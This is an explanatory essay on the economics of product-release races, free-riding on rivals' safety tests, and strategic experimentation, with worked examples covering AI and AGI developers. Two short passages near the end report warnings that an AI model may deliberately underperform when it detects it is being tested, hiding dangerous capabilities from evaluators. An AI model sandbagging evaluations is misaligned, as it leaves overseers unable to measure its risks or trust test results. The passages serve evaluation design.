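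For risky products, this would mean too few releases rather than too many, at least judged by the firms' own profits. That conclusion depends on each firm being free to wait. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) starts with a model in which people must choose in a fixed order and can err in either direction. Suppose three firms with tests that are 70 percent accurate decide in turn, and each wants only to be right. If the first two release, the third should release even if its own test found a fault, because it would still estimate about a 57 percent chance that the product is safe. Later firms learn nothing from its release and do the same. If they could also see the earlier test results, they would eventually find the right answer.

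None of these models includes a reward for moving first. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), the first of two firms to invest wins a larger share of the market, while the second learns from the first one's investment. In equilibrium, the firms either wait for each other, as they do here, or each try to invest first.

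## When does the race to release outweigh the wish to wait?

If the first firm to release keeps more of the market, B can lose customers while it waits for news from A. In game theory, a preemption game is a contest in which each player prefers to move just before the other. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave the standard analysis in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In their model, two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and whichever adopts first earns more until the other follows.

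### How undercutting cuts testing short

The same reasoning applies to a product that improves with testing. Suppose the first firm to release earns nothing after one month of testing, and $10 million more for each further month, up to $50 million after six months. The second firm earns $20 million, no matter when the first one released.

If A could count on going first, it would test for six months. But B would then release a day earlier to earn almost $50 million instead of $20 million. A would foresee this and release a day before B, and so on. The undercutting stops at three months, when each firm would earn $20 million whether it went first or second. One firm releases then and the other follows later. Together they earn $40 million instead of the $70 million they could have earned, and the first product reaches the market after half the testing.

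B gains from releasing first here only because A would delay its own release after losing the lead. If A had committed to releasing at six months regardless, B would have had the market to itself for only one day.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that waiting can be an equilibrium. Suppose each firm would earn $60 million if both released after a year of tests, which is more than either could earn by going first. Neither then has a reason to release earlier. Releasing at three months is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to rush would come second if it waited.

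A disaster that hurts both firms equally may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Suppose the first release exposes each firm to an expected loss of $15 million, whoever makes it. At three months, going first and going second are now each worth $5 million. The release date stays the same because the loss lowers both values equally. If the loss fell only on the firm that released first, the firms would wait until four and a half months.

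That paper assumes that the first firm to release takes the whole market. With most products, the second firm still gets a share, and it may also learn from the first firm's mistakes.

### Two firms that can release early or test

Choi and colleagues put the reward for being first and the benefit of learning from a rival into one model. It has the same two periods as their single-firm case, but now A and B each choose at the start whether to release early or hold the product back and test it. Each product is unsafe with probability λ, and the risk correlation ρ ties the two together. The chance that both are safe is

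(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.54, both products are safe 21 percent of the time when ρ is 0 and 46 percent of the time when ρ is 1.

A firm with the market to itself has the same profit and liability as in the single-firm case. Two firms selling in the same period normally split the market equally, so each has half the profit or liability. But if one firm released early on its own and its product proved safe, it keeps a share k of the market, between 1/2 and 1, when its rival arrives in the second period. The first-mover advantage is k − 1/2. If the early product proved unsafe, the rival can have the market to itself.

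Each firm keeps its test results private, but its rival can see what happens after it releases. If A releases and B waits, B can therefore combine its own test results with A's live experience before it decides.

Choi and colleagues focus on products that lose money on average in the first period, where λL is greater than 1 − λ. Otherwise, the two firms would do best together by releasing at once, and there would be no conflict to study. When L is 1, the condition requires λ to be above 0.5, which is an alarming level of risk, but when L is 4, λ only has to be above 0.2. They also assume that the tests are good enough for a firm to release in the second period if both firms waited and its own test was clean.

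### Racing when tests catch everything

Suppose first that tests are perfect (β = 1). The firms then learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't have learned by testing. Releasing early also loses money in the first period, and the head start only moves customers from one firm to the other. The two firms together would therefore do best if neither released early.

Each firm on its own compares two amounts:

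- Expected first-period loss from releasing alone: λL − (1 − λ)
- Expected gain from the head start: δ × (chance that both products are safe) × (k − 1/2)

The head start matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise at most one firm is selling in the second period.

If the gain is larger than the loss, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. This is a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

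Between these limits there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early. If both release early, A bears only half of the first-period loss, because it has only half of the market. A head start worth 70 percent of the full loss would therefore lead A to release if B does, but not if B waits. So each firm does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early release by both firms to fear of missing out. Both firms would prefer that both wait, but neither can bring this about by changing only its own decision.

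When k is 0.7 and δ, L and ρ are all 1, the firms race if λ is between 0.50 and 0.55. Racing and waiting are both equilibria from 0.55 to 0.58, and above 0.58 the firms wait. If the two products' risks were unrelated, the firms would race only up to about 0.52, and both equilibria would exist from there to about 0.54. More similar products make a race more likely because the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, which is when a head start is valuable.

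The case with two equilibria depends on a firm with half the customers paying half the damages. That is plausible for a fault that harms customers one at a time, but one copy of a model in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe. If A had to pay the full L for an unsafe product however small its market share, B's early release would halve A's first-period profit without reducing its liability. A would then have less incentive to follow B, and with perfect tests the fear of missing out would disappear.

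### A race that both firms lose

Real tests miss some faults. Suppose now that the two products are always either both safe or both unsafe, so ρ is 1, with δ and L still at 1 and k at 0.7. The formulas in Choi and colleagues then give each firm the following expected profit:

- Both release early: ½[2(1 − λ) − λ]
- Both wait: ½[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β²)]
- The firm releases early and its rival waits: 1.7(1 − λ) − λ
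- The firm waits and its rival releases early: 0.3(1 − λ)

When both firms wait, 1 − β² is the chance that at least one of the two tests misses a fault that both products have. Because the results are private, B may release an unsafe product even though A's test caught the fault. A firm that waits alone never pays damages, because it learns for certain from its rival's experience whether its own product is safe.

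If λ is 0.54 and β is 0.95, the profits are as follows, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.242, 0.138 |
| A waits | 0.138, 0.242 | 0.204, 0.204 |

If B waits, A earns 0.242 by releasing early and 0.204 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 0.19 by doing the same and 0.138 by waiting. A therefore releases early in either case, and so does B. Each earns 0.19, about 7 percent less than the 0.204 each would earn if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The result is the same as if no tests existed, because both firms skip tests that would have caught 95 percent of unsafe products.

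A slightly riskier product brings back the second equilibrium. If λ is 0.57, a firm whose rival waits earns 0.187 by waiting too and 0.161 by releasing early. But a firm whose rival releases early earns 0.145 by releasing early too and 0.129 by waiting. The firms may end up with 0.187 each or 0.145 each, depending on what each expects the other to do.

### A wait that both firms lose

With a riskier product and a weaker test, the firms can err in the other direction. If λ is 0.62 and β is 0.75, the profits are:

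| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.026, 0.114 |
| A waits | 0.114, 0.026 | 0.054, 0.054 |

A now does better by waiting, whatever B does. If B releases, A can watch the result for free and earn 0.114. If B waits, A earns 0.054 by waiting and 0.026 by releasing. Both firms therefore wait and earn 0.054 each. They would have earned 0.07 each if both had released early, so they lose about 22 percent of their possible profit.

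One early release would have been enough to show both firms whether their products were safe, because either both are safe or neither is. The firms' combined profit would again be 0.14, but the firm that released first would get only 0.026 of it. This is the volunteer's problem from the test-sharing contest, except that the volunteer here exposes the public to an untested product.

This is the insufficient entry described earlier, meaning too few early releases rather than too little testing. No firm in the model can avoid a test by using a rival's results, so we can't use the model to learn whether firms would delay testing in the hope that a rival will test for them. In one proposition, the paper describes early release in this case as the social optimum, but it uses the threshold that maximises joint profit.

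### What moves firms from waiting to racing

The next table gives the ranges of λ for tests of different precision, again with ρ = δ = L = 1 and k = 0.7. The last column is the joint-profit benchmark, the level of risk below which early release would maximise the firms' combined profit.

| Test precision (β) | Both release early | Mixed cases | Both wait | Early release is best for joint profit |
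|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | λ below 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.61: one firm releases | λ above 0.61 | λ below 0.64 |
| 0.85 | λ below 0.58 | almost none | λ above 0.58 | λ below 0.58 |
| 0.95 | λ below 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.58: both release or both wait | λ above 0.58 | λ below 0.53 |
| 1 | λ below 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.58: both release or both wait | λ above 0.58 | λ below 0.50 |

Competing firms wait too often for their own good when tests are weak, and release too early when tests are strong. At a precision of about 0.85, the race to release and the wish to wait balance, and the firms lose almost nothing by competing. Better tests make waiting much more valuable to the two firms together, but they do less to reduce each firm's fear of arriving second. The level of risk at which a firm stops following its rival into an early release is 0.58 at every precision in the table, because a firm that waits while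 its rival releases learns from the rival's customers whether the product is safe and has no use for its own test.

Better tests don't always make a race more likely, though. At λ = 0.55, the two firms are jointly best off releasing early until β reaches about 0.90. Between about 0.90 and 0.98, they race to the bottom. Above about 0.98, they may race or wait, because the test is good enough that both firms waiting is an equilibrium again.

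Raising the first-mover advantage, k, always makes early release more attractive to each firm, but it doesn't change their combined profit, because one firm's gain in share is the other's loss. In the race shown above, both firms would wait, as they should, if k were below about 0.59. In the example of excessive waiting, one firm would be willing to release first if k were above about 0.78, and the loss in joint profit would disappear. A policy that shrinks the head start would therefore help in the first case but not in the second.

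As λ rises, the typical problem changes from racing to excessive waiting and then disappears. With δ and L at 1, no early release is worthwhile once λ is above about 0.73, whether firms compete or coordinate. When λ is above two thirds, changing the first-mover advantage no longer turns racing into excessive waiting or the reverse.

A higher ρ generally makes both problems worse. It makes the firms more likely to meet in the market, which encourages a race, and it makes a rival's experience more informative, which encourages waiting. Which effect is stronger depends on whether B would act on bad news from A. Suppose λ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, A's product has failed, and B's own test was clean. If the test has a precision of 0.9, B puts the chance that its own product is unsafe at 29 percent and releases it anyway. If the precision is 0.7, B puts the chance at 55 percent and stays out. In the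 first case, B would release whatever happened to A's product, so it has no reason to free-ride, and A's early release only makes B more eager to release.

Firms can also wait too long when they learn nothing from each other. Choi and colleagues point out that when ρ is 0 and the first-mover advantage is small, B may hold back because A's product will probably fail and leave the market to B. Sharing information would not remove this reason to wait.

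### What is good for everyone else

The profits above leave out consumers and most victims of a disaster. Choi and colleagues find that when the total harm from an unsafe product is large enough and the two periods count about equally, total welfare, which includes both groups, is higher if neither firm releases early.

This applies even when the harm is not enormous. In the example of excessive waiting, with λ at 0.62 and β at 0.75, the public is better off with both firms waiting if D is above about 1.1 × (1 + C). If consumers gain as much as firms do, C is 1 and the threshold is a disaster costing a little over twice what a safe product earns in one period. Above that threshold, the firms' "insufficient entry" is better for society. In the example of the race, society is better off with the firms waiting if D is above about 0.94 × (1 + C). With C at 1 and D at only 1.5, society would gain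 from the race because customers get a useful product sooner.

Even if firms wait for test results, society can be worse off than if they never released the product. If C is 1 and D is 20, early release in the riskier example has an expected value to society of about −10.9. Waiting has a value of −4.7, compared with 0 for never releasing, because the firms still release after clean tests and the tests miss a quarter of unsafe products. Relying on the tests would be better for society than never releasing only if each test caught at least about 97 percent of unsafe products.

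The result also reverses if the second period matters much more than the first. Waiting postpones the harm that the tests miss, so people who care much more about later harm than earlier harm would rather find out at once. With a precision of 0.75 and perfectly correlated risks, the second period would have to count about 2.3 times as much as the first for the result to reverse.

Even when liability is set correctly, the firms still race when society wants them to wait, and wait when society wants an early release. If C is 1 and D is 2, the liability of 1 in both tables makes the firms' combined interest match society's.

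Choi and colleagues acknowledge a larger omission. The firms in their model cannot choose how much to invest in safety, because λ and β are both fixed. A firm in a hurry can skip the test, but it can't run a quick and careless one, or build a riskier product because its safety staff are working on something else.

### When speed and safety compete for the same money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

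They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level because, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and that a catastrophe means a loss of 20 for every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, the firm that builds AGI expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stays out while another builds it at the same risk expects −0.4 × 20 = −8. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than let another firm do so.

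Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, the extra resources may make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

Firms in such a race can't learn from a rival's live experience. In the model by Choi and colleagues, A's failure is useful to B because B survives it. If the first failure is fatal to everyone, B gains nothing by letting A go first, which removes the main reason to wait in their model. Waiting for a rival's test results could still make sense, but the choice here is between speed and safety in general and doesn't include using those results.

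### When one competitor is behind

Choi and colleagues treat the two firms as equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines what happens when one competitor leads. Its players are states racing for a military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait to learn more or use the technology. If it uses the technology, it chooses between more capable and safer versions. Choosing more capability improves the state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. The state that is behind may catch up while both wait, since knowledge grows partly by chance.

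Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on how much each side would hate to see the other win, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope of winning, the laggard doesn't use a risky version, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses a risky version because it has no other way to win. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind near the end of a race but close enough to win by cheating. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

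They also find that safety research can increase the total risk. Suppose a state uses a modest version of a technology, with a 5 percent chance of disaster, because the most capable version has a 20 percent chance. Researchers then halve the risk of the most capable version to 10 percent. If the state switches to that version, its chance of disaster doubles from 5 to 10 percent. Once a state is using the most capable version, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk, because it can't respond by switching to a more capable one. States reach that point earlier when enmity is high.

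The comparison with companies is loose. A firm that loses a product race usually loses market share rather than its security, so most commercial rivalry would fall in the moderate range. But a firm that expects a late release to bankrupt it may behave like the capable laggard and have little interest in waiting for anyone's test results.

### When a firm can't see what its rival is doing

A firm can free-ride only if it sees something its rival has done or found. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two firms that can't see each other's research or tell whether the other has already launched or given up. Each can pay to learn whether a product is worth launching, and the first to launch earns more. The model describes the months before a launch, when a competitor's preparations are secret.

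With nothing to learn from each other, the firms have no reason to wait and some reason to hurry, since each further month of research raises the chance that the other has already launched. Suppose a good product is worth $10 million to the firm that launches first and $6 million to the one that launches second. If there is a 25 percent chance that the rival will launch in the next month, a month's delay costs a firm with a good product $1 million on average, even if the research is free. Bai finds that firms moderately optimistic about the product may therefore skip research and immediately choose at random between launching and giving up, and that this is an equilibrium even when research costs nothing.

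If a firm starts out more pessimistic, it does research for a while, grows more confident as no bad news arrives, and then launches at a random time. When both firms start out very pessimistic, there is an equilibrium in which one gives up immediately and the other does the research. The firm that gives up isn't free-riding, because it will never see the other's results.

Secrecy has a different effect when firms hide only their failures. Bai contrasts this model with one by Catherine Bobtcheff, Raphaël Lévy and Thomas Mariotti, in which everyone sees a launch but a firm may give up unnoticed. A firm about to launch first worries that its rival may have found a fault and dropped out, so it does more research before launching. A firm that can see launches may therefore be more careful than one that sees nothing, even if nobody publishes a test result.

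### When a slower pace can hold

A firm that sees its rival's progress can also make its own restraint depend on that progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause their development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can go. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when the firms advance together no faster than safety research.

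Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 49 percent and cuts its rival's by about 18 percent. Safety research moves at half that speed, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.3 a year. Under the model's formulas, lasting restraint is impossible if the rate of disaster is below 0.1 a year, because each firm would rather race and take the risk. Between 0.1 and 0.2, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 0.2, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

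This is consistent with the argument that a shared disaster cancels out, because that argument compares being first with being second in a race that somebody will run anyway. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down reduces the danger directly, and its rival may slow down too after catching up. But the firms in this model can't learn anything from waiting for each other. They hold back only because safety research needs time, and they can't change how fast it goes.

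Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can keep new models secret before deploying them. A firm could then race and build a lead before its rival found out and responded. With the same numbers and a disaster rate of 0.15 a year, the firms can sustain pacing as long as each sees the other's new models within about three years. If the rate is 0.11, a delay of just over six months is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay.

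## Does waiting produce too little testing, or only later testing?

When firms wait for each other to test, the first test may come late, the firms may do too little testing in total, and people may use untested products in the meantime. Each of these losses can occur without the others. In the test-sharing contest between A and B, one test gave both firms the full answer, and one of them always ran it eventually, after 15 months on average. Testing was delayed, but there was no shortage of it, and customers were at risk only if the product was already on sale.

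Firms can test too little when they may need many tests to get an answer and don't know whether they will ever get one. They then have to decide when to give up, and a firm that ignores what its results are worth to a rival will give up too soon.

### Searching for something that may not work

Economists study this choice as a bandit problem, in which a player chooses between a slot machine that pays a known amount and one that may pay more or nothing. The player learns about the unknown machine only by playing it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the problem to several players who see each other's results. Those results are a public good, so each player has a reason to let the others experiment, which is called the free-rider effect.

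*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) solves a simpler version in which one success proves that the unknown machine is good. Suppose A and B each have a safety team, which can either do routine work worth $1 million a year or test a new safeguard. The safeguard works for both firms or for neither. If it works, a team testing it has a success every five years on average, so the arrival rate, *a*, is 0.2 per year. Each success is worth $15 million, so testing a safeguard that works is worth an average of $3 million a year. If the safeguard doesn't work, there are no successes. Both firms see all the results, and after the first success both use the safeguard permanently. The discount rate, *r*, is 0.1 per year.

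Let p be the current probability that the safeguard works, which falls as the teams test without success. A year of testing costs a firm $1 million in routine work and brings in 3p on average, a net cost of 1 − 3p. It also gives the firm a chance of about 0.2p of finding out that the safeguard works. That discovery is worth an extra $2 million a year from then on, or $20 million today, to each firm. A firm that counts only its own gain stops testing when

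1 − 3p = 0.2p × 20,

which is when p is 1/7, or about 14 percent. If the two firms coordinate, they count $40 million instead of $20 million and continue until p is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The general formula in the paper by Keller and colleagues gives the same answers. If s is the yearly value of routine work, g is the average yearly value of a working safeguard and N is the number of firms whose gains count, testing should stop at

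p = rs/[(r + Na)(g − s) + rs].

Starting from a probability of one half, the coordinated firms do up to 11.5 firm-years of testing and the rivals do up to 9.0, where a firm-year is one team testing full time for a year. If the safeguard works, the coordinated firms have a 10 percent chance of giving up on it, compared with 17 percent for the rivals.

The shortage grows with the number of firms, because the stopping point for rivals stays at 14 percent however many there are:

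| Firms | Firm-years if coordinated | Firm-years if rivals | Chance of giving up on a working safeguard, coordinated | Same chance, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 18.7 | 9.0 | 2% | 17% |

### Less testing, and slower

The rivals also take longer to do their testing. If A and B behave alike, both test full time until p falls to about 28 percent. After that, each does some routine work and leaves part of the testing to the other. Each spends 46 percent of its time on testing when p is 25 percent, but only 9 percent when p is 20 percent. Without a success, p takes about 6.7 years to fall to 20 percent, compared with 3.5 years for coordinated firms. The rivals then slow down so much that p never quite falls to 14 percent.

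The firms do better by taking turns. In one equilibrium, both test full time until p is about 28 percent, one firm continues alone until about 26 percent, and the other then takes over until 14 percent. They reach 20 percent after about 4.6 years and finish after 6.6. Keller and colleagues show that firms learn faster when they share the costly part of the testing more equally, but that taking turns doesn't change the total amount of testing as long as the firms swap roles a limited number of times. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, find that when one firm has better testing technology, the total is also the same in every equilibrium of the kind they study, and only the speed varies.

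In theory, though not in practice, firms could almost eliminate the shortage by swapping roles infinitely often, in ever shorter turns. Neither firm would then have a last turn, after which it could expect nothing more from its rival. Total testing would come close to the full 11.5 firm-years, but it would still happen too slowly. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) considers firms that can act only at fixed intervals. When results are public, the firms together run as many failed tests before giving up as a single firm would, in every Nash equilibrium.

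### When testing encourages more testing

Bolton and Harris also found an opposing incentive, the encouragement effect. If A's results today could lead B to test tomorrow, A has an extra reason to test today.

Keller and colleagues explain that the encouragement effect arises only if A's testing makes B more likely to test later and B's later tests are useful to A. In the safeguard example, A can encourage B only by having a success. But A then knows everything it wanted to know, so B's later tests are worthless to A. The encouragement effect is therefore absent, and the rivals stop testing at the same point as a single firm would.

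The encouragement effect returns when one success is promising but not conclusive. If a safeguard that doesn't work can still block an occasional attack by luck, A would want more evidence after one success, and B would now be more willing to help collect it. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, a 2010 paper on such inconclusive successes, finds this effect when players' choices depend only on their current beliefs. Even then, the free-rider effect dominates, according to *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015).

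Firms can also free-ride on information that none of them produces. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) examines players who don't discount the future and who receive some background information without testing. There is no encouragement effect in this case, and the players free-ride on the background information as well as on each other. Similarly, a developer that expects academics to find the faults in its model might do less testing itself.

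Hiding results can remove the shortage of testing or even lead to too much. In the model by Renault and colleagues, each firm sees whether its rival is still testing but not what the rival has found. If firm A keeps testing, firm B may suspect that A has had a success and keep testing too, which gives A a reason to continue. Suppose the firms take turns, each test costs $1 million, and a working safeguard has a one in five chance of producing a $15 million success in each test. The firms again start with a probability of one half that the safeguard works, and payoffs lose 10 percent of their value each round. If the safeguard doesn't work, the firms give up after eight tests when results are public, although 11 would be best for them jointly. When results are private and neither firm chooses at random, they run between 11 and 22 tests.

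### When the news is bad

These examples are about good news, a success that proves something works. Safety testers mostly look for faults, and a product looks safer the longer they find none. The safeguard example also leaves out any reward for being first and any harm to outsiders. It assumes a safeguard that works for A will also work for B.

In Keller and Rady's model, firms learn from bad news instead of good news. They choose between familiar equipment with a known cost and new equipment that may be cheaper but may also break down. Keller and Rady's example is aircraft makers trying lithium-ion batteries in place of nickel-cadmium ones. The firms learn by using the new equipment, so the model covers live experience rather than testing before release.

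Suppose the familiar equipment costs $1 million a year. The new equipment never fails if it is good. If it is bad, it fails once every five years on average, and each failure costs $15 million. One failure proves it is bad, so everyone goes back to the familiar equipment. When r is 0.1, a firm on its own would try the new equipment if the chance that it is bad were below 60 percent. Two coordinated firms would try it if that chance were below 71 percent. Two rivals that behave alike would start using it for part of their operations if the chance were below about 66 percent, and would use it as fully as coordinated firms if the chance were below 45 percent.

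If A uses the equipment for months without a failure, that is mildly good news and may lead B to use it too. A can then learn from B's experience, which is still useful because neither firm is certain yet. Having a rival therefore makes a firm more willing to try the equipment, though still less willing than would be best for the two firms together.

But more experience of this kind means more use of a product that may be dangerous. Keller and Rady count only the costs to the firms. If each failure also cost outsiders $15 million, the best limit for everyone would fall from 71 to 50 percent. The two rivals, with a limit of 66 percent, would then use the equipment too readily, and so would a single firm, with a limit of 60 percent.

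### When waiting does little harm

If the firm delays the release until the test is done, society may even gain from the delay, as Choi and colleagues found for products that could do enough harm. But the firm has to use the result. If it waits three months and then releases the product untested, it has only postponed the harm. At a discount rate of 10 percent, postponing $100 million of expected damage by three months saves about $2.5 million.

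A firm may also gain by waiting for a test to become cheaper. In the test-sharing contest, a result was worth $10 million to each firm and the test cost $2 million. Waiting a year costs a firm without rivals about $0.8 million, a tenth of its net gain, so it should wait only if the price of the test is falling by more than that each year, or 40 percent. For two firms that coordinate, the result is worth $20 million, so the price would have to fall by $1.8 million a year to justify waiting. A firm that ignores its rival's gain will therefore sometimes wait for a lower price when the pair would do better to test now.

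More accurate tests can justify waiting in the same way. Suppose today's test would catch 60 percent of faults and be worth $6 million to A, while next year's would catch 80 percent and be worth $8 million. If each test costs $2 million and A will run only one, A gains $4 million by testing now or about $5.4 million in today's money by waiting. This assumes the product stays off the market for the year.

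However, tests for dangerous AI capabilities may not improve with time. Bova and colleagues warn that existing tests could become less useful as models advance. A model may deliberately do badly when it detects that it is being tested. If developers train away the dangerous behaviour they can see, the model's dangerous abilities may also become harder to detect.

Waiting can also prevent wasteful duplication when results take time to arrive. In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) model a race in which investors try one after another to achieve an innovation, and each learns the outcome only after a lag. Anyone who invests while earlier results are pending may pay for a success that someone else has already achieved. If the lag is long enough, investors stop for a while and start again when the risk of being beaten has fallen.

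Total investment in this race is the same as a single funding agency would choose, so competition doesn't cause a shortage. The winner takes the whole reward, so others have nothing to free-ride on. The timing is still inefficient, because each competitor has only one chance to invest and is more inclined to rush. The agency knows it will have another chance, so it can slow down while results are pending.

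### When a second test is worth its cost

The value of a duplicate test depends on what it could find that the first one missed. If A and B run the same automated test on the same code library, the second run adds almost nothing. If they design their tests separately, each may catch faults that the other misses.

Suppose each test has a precision (β) of 0.7. If the two tests always miss the same faults, together they still catch 70 percent of unsafe products. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, so together they catch 91 percent. Halfway between, they catch about 80 percent.

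If the product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and would cause $100 million of damage if it is, an independent second test prevents $4.2 million of expected damage, well above its $2 million cost. The second test prevents nothing if both tests always miss the same faults, and it prevents $2.1 million, barely more than its cost, if the tests are halfway between that and independence.

A firm may still refuse to buy a worthwhile second test. If courts would make it pay only $30 million of the damage, the independent test saves it about $1.3 million, which is less than the test costs. When B waits for A's result and then skips its own independent test, both firms may save money while the public loses a useful check.

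Two tests are less likely to be independent if they share public questions or methods for drawing out a model's abilities. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them could pass both. A second evaluator therefore helps most if it looks for different faults or uses different methods.

### How thin testing hides a danger

Bova and colleagues use their model of dangerous capability tests to show what happens when there are too few tests. They rate danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and treat an AI system above 5 as unacceptably dangerous. Danger rises by one unit in each time step. A detection rate describes how well the tests cover each level of danger.

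If the detection rate is the same at every level of danger, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−kx), where k is the rate and x is how far the danger has risen above the threshold. The results fit a rate of 2 for the better tests and 0.5 for the thinner ones. When danger has reached 6, the chance of a missed crossing is 14 percent with the better tests and 61 percent with the thinner ones.

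The better tests detect the crossing an average of 0.5 steps after it happens, and the thinner ones 1.5 steps after. By the time danger reaches 10, the better tests have almost certainly detected the crossing, but there is just under a 10 percent chance that the thinner ones have missed it.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, so the detection rate there drops to 0.1. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10 percent for the better tests and 40 percent for the thinner ones. The average lag for the thinner tests falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the average excludes crossings they never detect. If the threshold is also above level 6, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

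The same formula shows how much free-riding could delay detection. The model treats new tests as independent of old ones, so their detection rates add. Suppose A and B build equally dangerous models, share their results, and each run different tests with a detection rate of 0.5. Their combined rate is 1, and the chance that they still haven't detected the crossing when danger reaches 10 is under 1 percent. If B stops testing and relies on A, that chance rises to about 8 percent, and the average lag grows from about one step to one and a half.

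These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations, which usually measure how often an AI model completes a set of tasks. Their own model also leaves out false alarms.

They expect competition to reduce spending on new tests as AI becomes more capable and the rewards for speed grow. In their simulation of this decline, estimates of danger stay accurate at first because developers paid for good tests early. The estimates then fall far behind the actual danger just after the models cross the threshold. Until then, the record of accurate estimates could persuade people that they understand the danger well.

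To avoid this, Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between dangers close to what current models can do and more severe ones. Tests of nearby dangers track progress, and tests of severe ones limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. They also warn against starting late, because a firm that waits has to build more tests in less time, with fewer past results to help it decide which level of danger to test for.

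## What changes when test results are shared?

In the test-sharing contest, one test gave both firms the full answer, and the firm that ran it gained nothing by going first. With AI models, B can usually reuse only part of A's result, and A may win customers by being first to show that its product passed a test.

### When a rival's result is worth waiting for

Two numbers bring these features into the contest. Once A has published, the spillover s cuts the cost of B's own test from c to (1 − s)c. The second number, m, is the profit that the first firm to test takes from its rival. Each firm still gains V from knowing the answer, so the payoffs are:

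- Test first: V − c + m
- Test second: V − (1 − s)c − m
- Both test on the same day: V − c each

Going second is better than going first only if sc is greater than 2m. The m is doubled because the firm that waits misses a gain of m and also takes a loss of m. If c is $2 million, as before, and m is $0.5 million, going second is better only if s is above 0.5.

There is also a lower threshold for s. If A is about to test, B can test on the same day or let A go ahead and copy. Copying saves B sc but costs it m, so B copies only if s is above 0.25. The outcomes below assume that V is $10 million and the discount rate is 0.1. Gains are in millions of dollars, valued at the time of the first test.

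| Spillover (s) | Outcome | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain | Average wait if the firms behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Both test at once | 8.0 | 8.0 | None |
| 0.4 | One tests at once, the other copies | 8.5 | 8.3 | None |
| 0.6 | Delay is an equilibrium | 8.5 | 8.7 | 6 weeks |
| 0.8 | Delay is an equilibrium | 8.5 | 9.1 | 4 months |
| 1 | Delay is an equilibrium | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7 months |

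When s is 0.4, each firm would rather test before its rival does, but neither wants to pay for a full test on the same day. If they can't settle who goes first, they will sometimes both test. This happens a quarter of the time if they behave alike and can react almost instantly.

When s is above 0.5, each firm tests at a random time, at a yearly rate of r(V − c + m)/(sc − 2m). Each firm expects $8.5 million however much they share, because the losses from delay again cancel the savings on the second test. If an untested product is sold during a seven-month wait, the expected damage is about $140 million, using the earlier rate of $20 million a month.

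So sharing saves the cost of duplicate tests but weakens the reason to go first. It can also weaken that reason by helping B catch up with A in the market. If m falls steadily from $0.5 million with no sharing to zero with full sharing, waiting pays once s is above one third.

A payment for the result has the opposite effect. If s is 1 and going first has no other advantage, B could pay A $1 million for the result. Each firm would then earn $9 million whether it went first or second, so neither would have a reason to wait.

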